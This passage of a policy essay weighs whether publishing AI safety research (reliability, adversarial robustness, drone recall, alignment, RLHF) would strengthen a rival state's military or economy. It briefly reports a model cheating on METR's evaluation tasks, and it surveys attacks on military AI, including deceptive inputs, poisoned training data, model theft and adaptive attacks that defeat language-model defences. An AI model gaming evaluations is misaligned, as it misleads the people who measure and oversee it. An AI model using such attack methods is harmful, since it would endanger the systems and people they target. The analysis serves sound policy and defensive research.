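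In a case like the Altius, a reliability method could take effect very quickly. The army would already own the drones, and once it trusted them enough, it could stop requiring operators to approve each attack. One person could then run many more drones at a time. This threshold effect would require no new hardware, and a rival might have trouble detecting it.

Suppliers may also refuse to let their models be used in weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out over several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Safety research that makes a model more reliable may change the mind of a company that withholds it because it makes too many mistakes, but not of one that objects to machines deciding whom to kill.

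The government has since tried to reduce the power of suppliers. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), the June order that also called for the new directive, tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that military missions depend on, or prevent its use. The order also makes research on "AI reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability" a priority, which shows that the US government sees military value in much of what others call safety research. But it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. To deploy weapons faster, the government might fund research that helps them pass their tests, or it might make the tests easier.

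By mid-2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft bill that would write the review process into law, specify criteria for testing and set up a record of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the administration's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees operational testing. With fewer testers, either weapons would wait longer for approval or officials would approve them on less evidence.

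### Chinese doubts about military AI

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is much less open about how it approves weapons, so the evidence about what it requires before fielding them is indirect. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12, and authors with other affiliations or none stated wrote 11.

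Many of these authors considered the AI they had unreliable and easy to deceive, and warned that it might attack friendly forces or civilians, or escalate a crisis. One article argued that limited reliability could make AI harder to use in military settings, which is close to saying that a weapon must reach a certain level of reliability before it is fielded. At least one expert called for caution in applying military AI. Others doubted that the PLA's standards and testing methods were good enough. If they were right, it would be hard to tell whether a weapon was reliable enough to field.

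Bresnick groups the concerns by type and gives examples of each, so the review is better evidence that they exist than of how common they are. Bresnick also counts recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage an author's career. That seems reasonable, but it may count some ordinary research proposals as complaints, and censorship could hide real ones. The people who raised these concerns may not know about the PLA's newest systems, and Bresnick does not claim that they influence its decisions.

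Despite their doubts about reliability, most of them also appear to have wanted China to keep developing these weapons, which they saw as its best chance of catching up with the United States. Later evidence on spending suggests that such doubts did not stop the PLA from investing. CSET has since analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes policies meant to speed up military modernisation, partly by using AI from civilian organisations. The PLA may keep the AI it buys in testing, so the contracts do not show what failure rate it would accept in combat.

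### Armies that do not wait

Khlaaf and West believe that safety thresholds for AI are falling. In nuclear engineering and defence, they argue, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. They believe that companies and organisations devoted to "AI safety" have taken over this decision for AI and used the fear of losing an arms race with China to justify weaker standards. They also criticise the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which had to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. It tested broad capabilities instead of fitness for a particular task, and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation.

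If Khlaaf and West are right, reliability research would add little military power, because armies would field the weapons without it. But they direct most of their criticism at AI developers, and their evidence concerns how people evaluate AI, not what failure rates commanders accept. They also mention that the US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations because of their security vulnerabilities, so at least one senior official was still trying to limit the military's use of AI.

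The war in Ukraine provides more direct evidence. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled weapons that armies have already deployed, including Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Russia's Lancet, which reportedly can find targets by itself. In February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia also began to use the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack a target with no link to an operator. Russia and Ukraine have deployed these weapons even though, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, modern AI often performs much worse in conditions that differ from those of its training, and engineers may not notice until the weapon is in combat.

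Both armies accepted these weapons' failure rates, but their decisions don't show how high those rates were. The decisions are consistent with the calculation above, in which a country tolerates more malfunctions when it badly needs each successful mission. Either army might reject the same rates in peacetime, or in a weapon with a much larger warhead.

In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Its planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They describe its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment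 with cheap drones.

In a contest of that kind, a drone that often fails can still be good value. At the hypothetical price of $2,000 per drone, one that succeeds half the time costs $4,000 per target destroyed, and one that succeeds three times in four costs about $2,700. An army would pay either price to destroy a tank worth several million dollars. The new command is weaker evidence about the fielding threshold because it covers unmanned systems in general, including drones that people steer by remote control.

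Slow procedures can also delay weapons, regardless of how often the weapons fail. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Withholding reliability research from a military with this problem would not prolong the delay.

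### Which weapons reliability holds back

The evidence doesn't support one answer for all weapons. A rough division looks like this:

| System | Main obstacle to wider use | What better reliability would add |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones whose targets a person selects | Production, organisation and trained operators | More successful missions from the same drones |
| Supervised defences against missiles and drones | Purchasing and approval procedures | More interceptions and fewer mistaken ones |
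| Attack drones that select their own targets | Doubts about reliability, together with law and policy, but less so in a major war | Possibly a large new force |
| Software that recommends targets | Few obstacles, since armies already use it | Better or faster recommendations |

Rules about autonomous weapons tend to concentrate on the drone or missile, so software that recommends targets is easy to overlook. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that target-selection software should itself count as a weapon system. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Whatever its failure rate, such software was reliable enough for the armed forces to use with people making the final decisions.

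A government deciding whether to share a reliability method mainly needs to know how close its rival is to fielding a new weapon. Suppose the rival has 1,000 drones that malfunction once in 200 missions, and the method halves this rate. If the rival already uses the drones, the method adds the equivalent of about three. If the rival is keeping them in storage, and there is even a one-in-ten chance that the method will lead it to use them, the expected gain is about 100. When the rival already uses an unreliable drone, the gradual improvement in reliability matters more than any effect on the decision to deploy it, and the government can estimate that improvement fairly well.

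Reliability research also affects accidents differently in the two cases. Suppose that several methods together cut the drones' malfunction rate from one in 200 missions to one in 2,000. An army that was already using the drones would go from 5 malfunctions per 1,000 missions to 0.5, unless it began to use them more riskily. An army that had been waiting for more reliable drones would start using them and go from no malfunctions to 0.5 per 1,000 missions.

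### General research and a particular weapon

Suppose that half of an army's attack drones fail, with 40 percent of all drones lost to enemy action such as jamming and 10 percent to mistakes by their own software. A method that halves the software's mistakes would cut the overall failure rate from 50 to 45 percent, so 1,000 drones would do the work that previously took 1,100. They would do the work of 1,500 only if the method also halved losses to enemy action. All these figures assume that a method developed for delivery drones works equally well in a weapon, which it probably would not.

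Other errors begin outside the AI system. During the campaign in Iran, American forces struck a girls' school they had mislabelled as a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. Reducing a model's error rate does not correct wrong entries in the target list it is given.

Researchers also disagree about how much general AI work helps with a specific weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small and that armies can therefore easily repurpose civilian advances. Khlaaf and West stress that a general evaluation cannot show that a model is fit for a particular military task. They compare this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design and no test exists for vehicles in general. Both can be right, because a method is easier to reuse than the evidence that it works. Chinese engineers could copy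 the American laboratory's drone training method, but they would still have to test their own weapon to learn whether it malfunctioned on fewer than one mission in 1,000.

They would also need suitable data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that is trained on vehicles in forests and then misidentifies them in the desert. Several writers in Bresnick's review worried that China, which has not fought a war for more than four decades, lacks the combat data to train its weapons. Its exercises are less intense than real fighting, and some of its naval data exist only on paper. A published method that depends on plentiful battlefield data would help Russia or Ukraine more than it would help China.

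Methods that work with very little data, or that replace combat data with realistic simulation, would help militaries that lack combat data. Chinese authors have called for research on both. A laboratory that worries about the PLA should be more careful with these methods than with a technique that halves the failure rate of drones whose makers already have all the data they need.

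## Robustness against an enemy and obedience to a commander

Testers choose the conditions in which they measure a weapon's reliability, but in a war the enemy chooses many of the conditions and looks for ones in which the weapon fails. In the example of the army that loses 40 percent of its attack drones to enemy action and 10 percent to mistakes by its own software, suppose the army belongs to state B and all the enemy action is jamming by state A. Of every 1,000 drones, 500 succeed. A reliability method that halves the software's mistakes raises that to 550. A robustness method that halves the losses to jamming raises it to 700. It also halves the value of the jammers A has already paid for, which now stop 200 drones instead of 400.

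Deliberate attacks also tend to affect many systems at once. If 1,000 drones fly a mission and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning for unrelated reasons, about one will malfunction. But if they all run the same software, a trick that fools one will probably fool the others. Sending more drones can make up for ordinary failures, but it does little against an enemy who knows how to fool them. A defence against such a trick can therefore be worth more to B than a large improvement in the average failure rate.

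A loses a countermeasure only if it had one or would have found one in time. It loses nothing from a defence against a trick that only vandals use, and it can still shoot down a drone that it can't deceive.

### Deception, corrupted data and jamming

Much of the research on attacks of this kind comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the Pentagon. Its official Matt Turek, whom DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes, gave the example of a specially designed sticker that might make an image-recognition system take a tank for a school bus. The main kinds of interference are these:

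| Interference | How it works | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive inputs | Decoys, printed patterns or noise in the sensor data make the system misread what is in front of it | Training on examples of such tricks; comparing several kinds of sensor |
| Corrupted training data | The enemy plants false examples, from which the system learns a wrong rule | Checking where data came from; screening out suspicious examples |
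| Jamming and false signals | Radio noise cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, or a false signal leads it astray | Switching frequencies; navigating by camera; carrying on without a link |
| Model theft | The enemy copies the system, or reconstructs it from its answers, and practises attacks on the copy | Restricting access; protecting the software on drones that the enemy may capture |

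Most research concentrates on the AI model, but an enemy can also attack elsewhere. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the DARPA programme manager Nathaniel Bastian lists other targets, including the sensors, the data links and the system's surroundings. A rival that copied the best published defences for models would therefore still have to protect the rest of its drones, and some of A's countermeasures would still work against them.

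Software that only defends computer networks can be attacked too. The US Army wants AI agents that watch its network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) warned that vulnerable agents would make matters worse, because adversaries could attack the agents themselves.

### DARPA's search for general defences

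DARPA set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because defences at the time were too narrow. According to the agency's programme description, *GARD*, they worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

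The researchers, who came from Google, IBM, the University of Chicago and elsewhere, released much of what they built to the public:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers try their defences against known attacks. They can change the scenario, DARPA (2021) explained, to check that a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that the programme developed further. It covers deceptive inputs, corrupted data, model theft and attempts to extract information about the training data.
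- A set of images for studying how well printed patterns fool object detectors in the real world.
- A collection of sample defences on which researchers can practise.

Turek said in March 2024 that GARD had also produced state-of-the-art defences, and that DARPA had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI through the armed forces. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to end. GARD improved ways to build and test defences, but it did not establish how well a fielded weapon would withstand an enemy's attacks.

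A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), takes up that question. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most demonstrations of attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and could see inside the system. SABER is to assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous vehicles in realistic exercises. The plan runs for 24 months:

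1. Four months of preparation.
2. Nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, including four separate exercises to measure how attackers and defenders perform.
3. The same again with drones.
4. A final stage in which the team writes up the tactics that worked.

Proposals were due in May 2025, so the programme should not finish before mid-2027. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the Army needs to know that unmanned ground vehicles can withstand such attacks before deploying them at full scale. Robustness research can therefore have the same threshold effect as reliability research, at least in the US Army.

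### How well the defences work

In laboratory tests, attackers can still often defeat AI systems that were designed to resist them. On a standard test with small photographs, the best image classifiers are right nearly every time if nobody interferes. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their most robust classifier was right 74 percent of the time when attackers made tiny changes to the images, about 3 points better than the previous record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

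Neither figure carries over to a battlefield. The attackers in such studies usually know much about the system and can try repeatedly, while an army may never have seen the inside of its enemy's drone. But a laboratory test of small photographs also leaves out smoke, broken sensors and jamming. DARPA concludes in its description of SABER that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

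How much A loses by sharing a defence depends largely on how fast A can adapt. Suppose A has a trick that stops 80 of every 100 drones B sends, and a shared defence cuts this to 20. A then stops 60 fewer drones per 100, but if it can adjust the trick and recover nine-tenths of the original effect, it stops 72, only 8 fewer than before. The results for language models suggest that attackers often can adapt, but those attackers had time to experiment. In the first days of a war, A might have to fight with the countermeasures it already had, so a defence that fails within a month could still help B win a short campaign.

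### When a rival's robustness helps the sharer

If A publishes a defence and B adopts it, A also knows roughly what it will face and can look for weaknesses at home. Other researchers will look for them too. GARD's manager made this argument when the programme released its tools, and MeriTalk quotes him comparing the approach to cryptography, which has improved through being open to attack.

A good cipher stays secure after its design becomes public because its users keep a key secret, but most defences for AI models have no equivalent of the key, so anyone who knows the defence can search for inputs that defeat it. This exposes A's own weapons as well as B's. Turek's description of GARD suggests a compromise: DARPA gives general tools to everyone, and the Pentagon adapts them to its own needs. However, China's military can adapt them too, and A would know less about the adapted version than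 about the published one.

A may also want B's systems to be hard to provoke. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI weapon that patrols a border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and returns fire or recommends it. A militia or a smuggler could exploit the same weakness by firing a few shots or feeding false readings to the sensors, starting a clash that neither government wanted. If B's system can tell a warning shot from an attack, it is harder for outsiders to drag A into a war.

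Whether A can safely share a defence with B depends partly on which mistake the defence prevents. A would like B's weapons to overlook its tanks, but it would rarely want B's border patrols or missile-warning systems to report an attack that isn't happening. A can therefore share defences against false alarms in such systems without giving up much military advantage. This is less true for attack drones, because A may rely on decoys to make them detect targets that aren't there. GARD also aimed for general defences, and the more general a defence is, the harder it is to share only its protection against false alarms.

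### A drone group with a recall function

Robustness limits what an enemy can do to a system, and controllability determines how its own commander can use it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a group of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks, which might belong to a different unit, and who would be responsible if that search led to an unlawful attack.

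A commander who can recall the drones can launch them immediately, keep watching the tanks and call off the attack if the situation changes. The drones then hit fewer wrong targets on any given mission, but the commander may also launch them in cases that previously looked too uncertain.

Suppose an attack has probability p of being a mistake, a mistaken attack does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and a recall order, when needed, works with probability r. If we ignore the cost of the flight, launching is worthwhile when 1 − p > 9p(1 − r). Without recall, p must be below 10 percent. If recall works nine times out of ten, p can be as high as about 53 percent.

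Suppose the commander receives 100 reports of enemy tanks. Each of the first 50 has a 5 percent chance of being mistaken, and each of the other 50 has a 40 percent chance.

| | Groups launched | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Recall works 90% of the time, same launches as before | 50 | 47.5 | 0.25 |
| Recall works 90% of the time, commander launches whenever worthwhile | 100 | 77.5 | 2.25 |
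| Commander expects 90%, but jamming reduces it to 45% | 100 | 77.5 | 12.4 |

If the commander keeps launching only against the clearer targets, recall makes the drones much less dangerous and no stronger. If the commander instead uses recall to attack more often, the drones make 63 percent more correct attacks, while mistakes hardly fall. The group becomes a stronger weapon because its commander can use it on more occasions, even though each drone's warhead and range are unchanged. The second outcome is clearly worse for A, which suffers 30 more successful attacks and gains almost nothing in safety.

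The last row of the table shows a conflict between robustness and controllability. The usual answer to jamming is to build drones that don't need a radio link, but they are hard to recall if an order can't reach them. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a chosen target without a connection.

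Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it goes home, A can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it. Designers can also give it limits before launch. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons already required such weapons to complete an attack within the time their commander intended. A drone with a time limit and a boundary can give up the search for scattered tanks without a radio link, although somebody has to set the limits well in advance. A secure way to recall drones under jamming would avoid much of this trade-off, so it would be both an excellent safety measure and a valuable military one.

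Recall also makes drones more useful for coercion. A threat works only if the other side expects to be spared for giving in. B could send drones towards one of A's ships, demand that it leave disputed waters, and call them back once the ship left. If B could not recall them, the ship's captain would have no reason to comply after the launch. But recall would also make the launch less frightening, because A would know that B could still change its mind, and it would give the two governments time to correct a mistake by telephone.

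As with reliability, sharing a way to recall the drones does the most good when B already uses them, but it could give B a new force if B has held off using them.

### Obedience to whoever does the training

Alignment raises the same problem more broadly, since it concerns everything a system tries to do and not only whether it stops when told. Alignment training serves whoever carries it out, as in RAND's example of human feedback. The White House memorandum of June 2026 defines a related term, "steerability", as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", but doesn't specify whose objectives.

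A perfect alignment method would rule out attacks that nobody had ordered, but it would not prevent an attack that B's leaders wanted, and it might make one easier. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and an army that doubts whether its machines will follow a plan has to keep people watching them. A fully obedient system removes both restraints. How much power this adds depends on how badly existing systems behave. If B's models already follow orders in nearly all cases, better alignment will mostly prevent rare accidents. But if B has kept a capable planning system away from its weapons because the system sometimes pursues its own goals, alignment might be the last thing B needs before using it.

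A military also has to make sure that its system obeys the right people. The memorandum forbids companies to disable military AI, or to make substantial changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. With limited exceptions, it directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. If a developer trains a model to refuse some military tasks, the developer may consider the model perfectly aligned while the Pentagon considers it uncontrollable. Research that helps the developer make those refusals reliable could also help a military train models to follow its orders.

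### What the US and Chinese governments want

The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet this definition without a person approving each attack. The Pentagon told NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop when it uses autonomous capabilities, and that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

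The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft bill is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The bill would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee evidently regards control as a condition for using these weapons widely, which is how the commander in the example treats the recall function.

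Senator Ruben Gallego does not trust the administration to preserve that condition. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of revising the Pentagon's approval rules quickly. He asked what would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

China's government also says it wants people to stay in control. Its December 2021 position paper on military AI called for safer, more reliable and more controllable technology, and for weapons that remain under human control and that people can halt at any time. Recent statements have been more general. China's defence minister proposed wider international oversight of how countries develop and use AI, according to Infox.ru's *Китай призвал усилить международный контроль за искусственным интеллектом*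 (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called for a global framework based on broad consensus, according to People's Daily's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

In a paper for UN talks in 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to exceed people's expectations. Under this definition, a drone group with a working recall function would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon, however many targets it selected for itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that definitions with such extreme thresholds leave out most weapons that armies have already deployed or will soon deploy.

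## How safety methods add to economic output, and output to arms

Safety research can also strengthen a rival without being used in weapons. If a method makes AI products more useful, the rival's economy grows, and its government can spend some of the added income on arms. The clearest case of safety research turning into a commercial product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alignment researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want, which is also what customers pay for.

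### From human feedback to a product

A language model fresh from its basic training only continues text. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more requests for stories. To make it follow instructions, they hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

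1. The contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 requests.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to earn higher scores.

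The result was InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its largest version to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment work was a better investment than a larger model for the tasks their customers set.

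The small model did what people asked, though it knew no more than the large one. The judges were rating answers to everyday requests, nearly half of which asked the model to write something. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples before each request, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers 71 percent of the time, down from 85 percent. Skilled users could therefore already get part of the benefit through prompting, and the training gave it to everyone else.

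OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. Developers still use RLHF and related techniques to bring models closer to what users want, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a Washington research organisation. But much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. Human ratings matter most where no such check exists, such as in making an answer clear or deciding when to refuse. China would gain little if an American laboratory explained basic RLHF today, because Chinese developers have used the method for years.

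### Did this work mainly speed up AI?

Safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF was worth its side effects. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on revenue, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He expected safety research in general to cause only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI.

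A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT was worth an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano answered that $10 billion would then be 2 to 5 percent of the total, which might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would go more directly into AGI and so speed it up by perhaps three to five times as much. Multiplying the two estimates gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a much larger difference by starting a race between companies.

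Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which an outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF, and which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that it seemed commercially unviable. Other commenters thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use. The obvious test would be to compare two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. But OpenAI had trained the model without reinforcement learning on answers that people had rated highly, so it had benefited from human feedback too.

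Even by the critic's estimate, RLHF was a modest accelerator of AI as a whole, although both sides were guessing. A government concerned about relative gains would also care who benefited first. OpenAI, an American company, published the InstructGPT method months before it released ChatGPT, and still made the first hugely popular product with it.

### Model designs inspired by interpretability

RAND mentions "a few cases" in which interpretability research inspired more efficient designs, but does not name them. The best-known case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described a mechanism inside language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. If a text has mentioned "Captain Okafor", the mechanism helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Captain".

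Most language models do this with attention, which compares each word with all the words before it and becomes expensive for long texts. Three later designs tried to do without most of that expense:

- **H3.** Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), turned the copying mechanism into a test. Earlier cheap alternatives to attention did badly on it, and they designed H3 to pass.
- **Hyena.** Poli and colleagues (2023) used tests of the same kind to guide their design. It matched a standard model of modest size with about 20 percent less computing power for training.
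- **Mamba.** Gu and Dao (2023) simplified H3 and used the copying task as one of their tests.

Hyena's saving of 20 percent was useful but modest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the saving equaled about two and a half months of progress. Interpretability also deserves only part of the credit, because it supplied a good test but the designs drew on older work in signal processing. Chinese developers have benefited from this line of research too. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) combines attention with layers from the same broad family that need less computation. RAND is right that this route exists, but so far it has been indirect and its effect small.

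### What reliability is worth

RLHF made models more pleasant to use, but companies that want to hand over whole pieces of work also need models that seldom fail. The best-known measurements of this reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five.

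Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

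Between the two Claude Opus models, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by less than half. The margins of error are wide enough that some of this could be due to chance. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the table doesn't include the newest models.

METR fits a simple curve to each model's results, and the last row of the table is enough to reconstruct it. On this curve, the early Mythos model would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 68 minutes, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. The true figure could be quite different. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models.

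The same curve can be used to estimate roughly what a reliability method would add. Suppose the American laboratory's method also worked on language models and halved the failure rate on three-hour tasks, from 20 to 10 percent. If the curve kept its shape, the 80 percent horizon would rise from 3.1 to about 8.5 hours. Horizons have been doubling about every 129 days, so this would equal roughly six months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

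Alignment affects these numbers too. METR could not give a firm horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A customer who wants working software would presumably use the lower figure, so training such a model to solve more of those tasks honestly could be worth a great deal.

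### Whether unreliability limits business use

Models do worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's measurements. The extrapolation puts the 80 percent horizon, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time, at 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make their horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for any model, and Anthropic, which has not released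 comparable data, may be ahead.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's results on longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, although the newest models came much closer to METR's standard than those of a year before.

The effect on a business depends on what it costs to catch mistakes. Suppose a task costs $300 if a person does it and $10 if an agent does. Having a person check the agent's result costs $60, and redoing a task the agent got wrong costs another $300. A mistake that nobody catches costs $3,000.

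| Agent's success rate | Cheapest way to use it | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Check everything | $220 | $80 |
| 80% | Check everything | $130 | $170 |
| 90% | Check everything | $100 | $200 |
| 99% | Check nothing | $40 | $260 |
| 99.9% | Check nothing | $13 | $287 |

The company can stop checking once the agent fails less than about once in 45 tasks. This resembles the reliability threshold for fielding a weapon, except that the agent is already useful before reaching it. Any gain in reliability saves money, and reaching the threshold also frees the people who did the checking.

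Surveys suggest that many companies are still below it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 68 percent of agents in use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The practitioners named reliability as their greatest challenge. McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* reported that 23 percent of organisations were expanding their use of agents and another 39 percent were experimenting with them. Nearly a third of respondents whose organisations used AI reported harm from inaccurate results. Models have improved a great deal since both surveys, so these figures are probably out of date.

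The surveys also give little information about businesses that don't use AI. When the US Census Bureau asked such firms in 2023 and 2024 why they had no plans to start, the most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business. Reliability research would persuade few of them directly. It does more to persuade large companies and governments, which CNAS expects to be more cautious buyers than consumers.

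### From national output to arms

If a safety method adds 0.1 percent to the GDP of a state that spends a fixed 2 percent of GDP on defence, the defence budget grows by 0.002 percent of GDP. In a $20 trillion economy, roughly the size of China's, output would rise by $20 billion a year and the defence budget by $400 million.

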